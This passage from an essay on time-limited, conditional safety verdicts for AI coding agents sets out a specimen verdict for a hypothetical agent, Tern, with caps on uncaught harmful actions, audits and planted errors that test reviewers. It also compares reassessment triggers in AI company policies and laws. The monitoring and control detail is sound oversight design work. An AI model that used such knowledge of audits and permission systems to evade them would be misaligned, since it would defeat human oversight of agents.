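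Boeing extended MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling, not because of the favourable rating, so this is mostly a case of ordinary drift. But the belief that MCAS was a minor function helped get it removed from the manual, which weakened the pilots' oversight.

### A specimen verdict

Suppose a software company has assessed a coding agent called Tern. Instead of "Tern is safe", the evaluator writes:

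> From 1 February to 31 July 2027, Tern 2.3 will cause at most 25 uncaught harmful actions a month on average, as long as the company keeps to the limits below. A harmful action is one that the user did not ask for and that takes more than an hour to undo. This verdict does not cover work on live systems or customer data.

| Condition | Value when tested | Limit | Who checks, and how | What happens at the limit |
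|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60,000 sessions a month | 100,000 | Automatic counter | New assessment starts at 80,000; no new sessions that month after 100,000 |
| Autonomy | Up to 4 hours without a person; no access to live systems, customer data or email | Same | Permission system | Session ends or action fails |
| Harmful actions | 1 per 2,000 sessions | 1 per 1,000 | Audit team, from at least 2,000 random sessions a month | Fallback if audits find 11 or more in three months |
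| Reviewers' catch rate | 82% | 75% | Audit team, from 200 planted errors a month | Fallback if reviewers catch fewer than 150 |
| Model and tools | Tern 2.3 with listed tools | No change | Release manager | New version starts in fallback |
| Irreversible harm | None | None | Any employee can report it | Head of audit suspends Tern within an hour |
| Expiry | – | 31 July 2027 | Permission system | Fallback |

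"Fallback" means a narrower use that an earlier assessment supports, with 20,000 sessions a month, none longer than an hour, and a person approving every command. The head of audit reports to the company's board instead of the product team. Only the board can renew the verdict or change a limit. If Tern has just breached a limit, the board can't loosen it until a new assessment is complete.

The headline figure comes from the three numerical limits. At 100,000 sessions a month and one harmful action per 1,000 sessions, Tern takes 100 harmful actions a month, and reviewers who catch 75% of them let 25 through. At the values the evaluator measured, about 5 get through. Use can therefore grow and review can get a little worse without making the verdict false.

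The exposure limit will probably end this verdict before the expiry date does. If use grows by 15% a month, it will reach 80,000 sessions after about two months and 100,000 about seven weeks later. The evaluator has those seven weeks to complete a new assessment. The expiry date covers changes that nobody thought to include in the list of triggers.

The audit trigger can miss a serious breach of the limit. If the true rate is twice the limit, there is a 35% chance that the trigger misses the problem for the whole quarter. At three times the limit, that chance falls to 3%. If the rate is exactly at the limit, the trigger gives a false alarm 4% of the time.

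The planted errors give a faster warning. Reviewers have only about a 4% chance of catching fewer than 150 in a month if their catch rate is still 80%, but a 93% chance if it has fallen to 70%.

### What forces a new assessment under existing rules

Existing rules usually require a new assessment for a more capable model. They differ much more in how they treat wider use or weaker oversight of the same model.

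| Rule | New or changed model | Wider or different use | Weaker oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Yes | Part of some thresholds, but does not bring the next assessment forward | Anthropic must report it, usually in the next risk report |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Yes | Yes, if a significant change in deployment conditions makes earlier reports inapplicable | Not among the listed examples |
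| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Yes | Large internal deployments count at some capability levels | Not a separate trigger |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Yes | Yes, if the change is material | Yes, if protections become materially less effective |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if new or substantially modified | Extensive internal use counts | Not a separate trigger |
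| FDA change plans | Yes, for significant changes outside the plan | A new intended use counts, but more patients do not | Only if it changes the device or its intended use |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) governs how the company handles catastrophic risks, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It sets "capability or usage" thresholds. The misalignment threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. An unchanged model can therefore cross that threshold if it is used more widely.

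However, wider use doesn't bring the next assessment forward. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it has to publish an extra analysis only if it releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. If staff gave ten times as much work to a model that had already been assessed, the company could wait for the next scheduled report.

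The policy treats weaker oversight similarly. After describing a protection in a risk report, Anthropic must either keep it or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. Readers could therefore keep trusting a verdict for months after one of the protections behind it had changed. Anthropic must also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

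OpenAI's framework has a broader trigger, which covers significant changes in deployment conditions such as enabling fine-tuning (letting customers train the model further), releasing the model's weights or adding significant new features. Turning off human approval could also qualify. A steady rise in the number of users fits the wording less well, since no single decision marks the change.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to the specimen. Companies that sign its safety chapter must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their argument for acceptable risk would no longer hold. They must update their report on a model if one of those conditions occurs, if use of the model changes materially or if a serious incident undermines the argument. They must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.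 The company is the first to judge whether a change counts as material, which makes this trigger weaker than a numerical limit such as 100,000 sessions, where there is much less room for dispute.

Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, large developers must write and follow their own safety framework and review it every year. They must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must also review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law lets each developer set its own thresholds, so its effect depends on how good each framework is.

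The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI get certain future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the planned changes, their risks and how it will test each one. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. An AI company could handle wider use the same way, by agreeing in advance which test results would let Tern go from 100,000 sessions to 200,000.

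These plans cover changes to the device, but not changes in how doctors use it. A scan-reading program may be safe while radiologists check every image. If they start skimming, the plan doesn't require a new assessment, because the maker hasn't changed anything. The specimen's planted errors are meant to cover this kind of change in the use of AI agents.

### When limits begin to bind

A company that writes its own limits can also rewrite them, and critics can cite Anthropic's record. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates that it once completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months in the next version of the policy, in October 2024, explaining that rushed tests were of lower quality. In May 2025, the month it activated stronger security standards, it excluded more kinds of malicious insider from the people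 those standards had to stop.

The change in February 2026 was larger. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the main misalignment risks. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, based on a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic still published a sabotage report for Opus 4.6, and version 3 introduced regular risk reports.

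Version 3 also dropped the policy's best-known promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean Anthropic would pause if its protections fell behind.

Some critics said that Anthropic employees had told them the policy bound the company, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. They argued that a commitment the company can change whenever it becomes inconvenient is only a statement of intent. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, write that dropping the promise to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and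 that a report in which the company admits to high risk and justifies going ahead won't provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones.

Anthropic (2026) gave two main reasons for the rewrite. First, if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and one company might be unable to achieve the protections planned for later models under the old policy. Second, the thresholds were much vaguer in practice than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either.

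The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger enormous costs. Williams and Freund point out that the promise to pause had always had an escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. They were critical at first but came to think that honesty about the constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They would still have liked more firm commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

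Events since then partly support both sides. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the new threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the declaration on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Declaring a threshold early is easier when the declaration doesn't force a pause, which supports Anthropic's argument about incentives. But METR had already found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold, so the declaration may not have been early.

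Later that month, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company described this as a precaution, not a response to an incident. The delay shows that a company can slow down without a rule that forces it to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but without such a rule, outsiders have no published measure of what would satisfy it.

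Much of this dispute concerns promises to stop developing AI, which restrict a company far more than most of the limits in the specimen. The risk of falling behind competitors is a serious reason not to promise a pause of unknown length, but a much weaker reason not to promise a new assessment when use doubles, or a return to human approval when reviewers miss too many planted errors.

For those cheaper limits, the best protection against rewriting them for convenience is to make changes slow and visible. Anthropic already requires its board to approve policy changes, in consultation with a trust that appoints some of the board, and publishes a record of the changes. The specimen also bans loosening a breached limit before a new assessment. Some rewriting is still desirable, since first limits are often wrong. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy made oversight stricter by letting the trust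 request outside reviews of risk reports.

### Customers, competitors and paperwork

Customers may ignore the conditions. Many Claude Code users had written broad rules to avoid permission prompts, and there is little reason to expect them to respect a limit in a document they haven't read. So the developer should build as many limits as possible into the software. Tern's permission system can end a session after four hours even if the user hasn't read the conditions. It can't make anyone read code carefully, so the company has to measure how carefully users read it and act on the result. If a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't enforce either kind of limit, and the verdict should assume that users will remove them.

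A buyer may also well choose a competitor's product declared "safe for enterprise use" over one whose verdict is a table of seven conditions. The evaluator can help by putting the main limits in a sentence short enough to repeat in full: "Tern is approved for routine coding, up to 100,000 sessions a month, until 31 July 2027." A salesperson can still leave out the session cap and the date, but a buyer who checks the verdict will notice.

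Some evidence suggests that cautious companies don't always lose business. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible practices attract staff, and that other companies copy these practices once candidates explain why they turned those companies down. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in making this claim, and it concerns recruitment more than sales. Common rules would be a more dependable answer, because buyers can easily compare limits if every seller has to state them in the same form.

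The last objection is that frequent renewal becomes routine paperwork. An evaluator who has renewed a verdict five times without finding anything will be tempted to change the date and sign it again, much as users approve permission prompts. Renewing less often isn't a good solution when use grows quickly. If a system gained users as fast as Codex did in the first half of 2026, a six-month verdict would cover roughly a sevenfold increase in users.

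Most renewals should be short and tied to new evidence. If use, permissions and the model are all within their limits, the evaluator could update the numbers on one page and repeat only the tests most likely to have changed. A full assessment would follow whenever a trigger fires, and at least once a year. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a similar practice for safety goals. The company aimed to have, by January 2027, an internal method that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as outside participants in its reward programme do. It recorded the goal as complete in October after comparing its automated system with the programme's results. Anthropic graded its own work, but readers can at least see what it compared.

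The company can also test the renewal process. Once a year, without warning the evaluators, the board could have someone enter a false figure that puts Tern over one of its limits, such as 120,000 sessions in a month. If the evaluators renew the verdict anyway, the board knows they aren't checking the figures against the limits.
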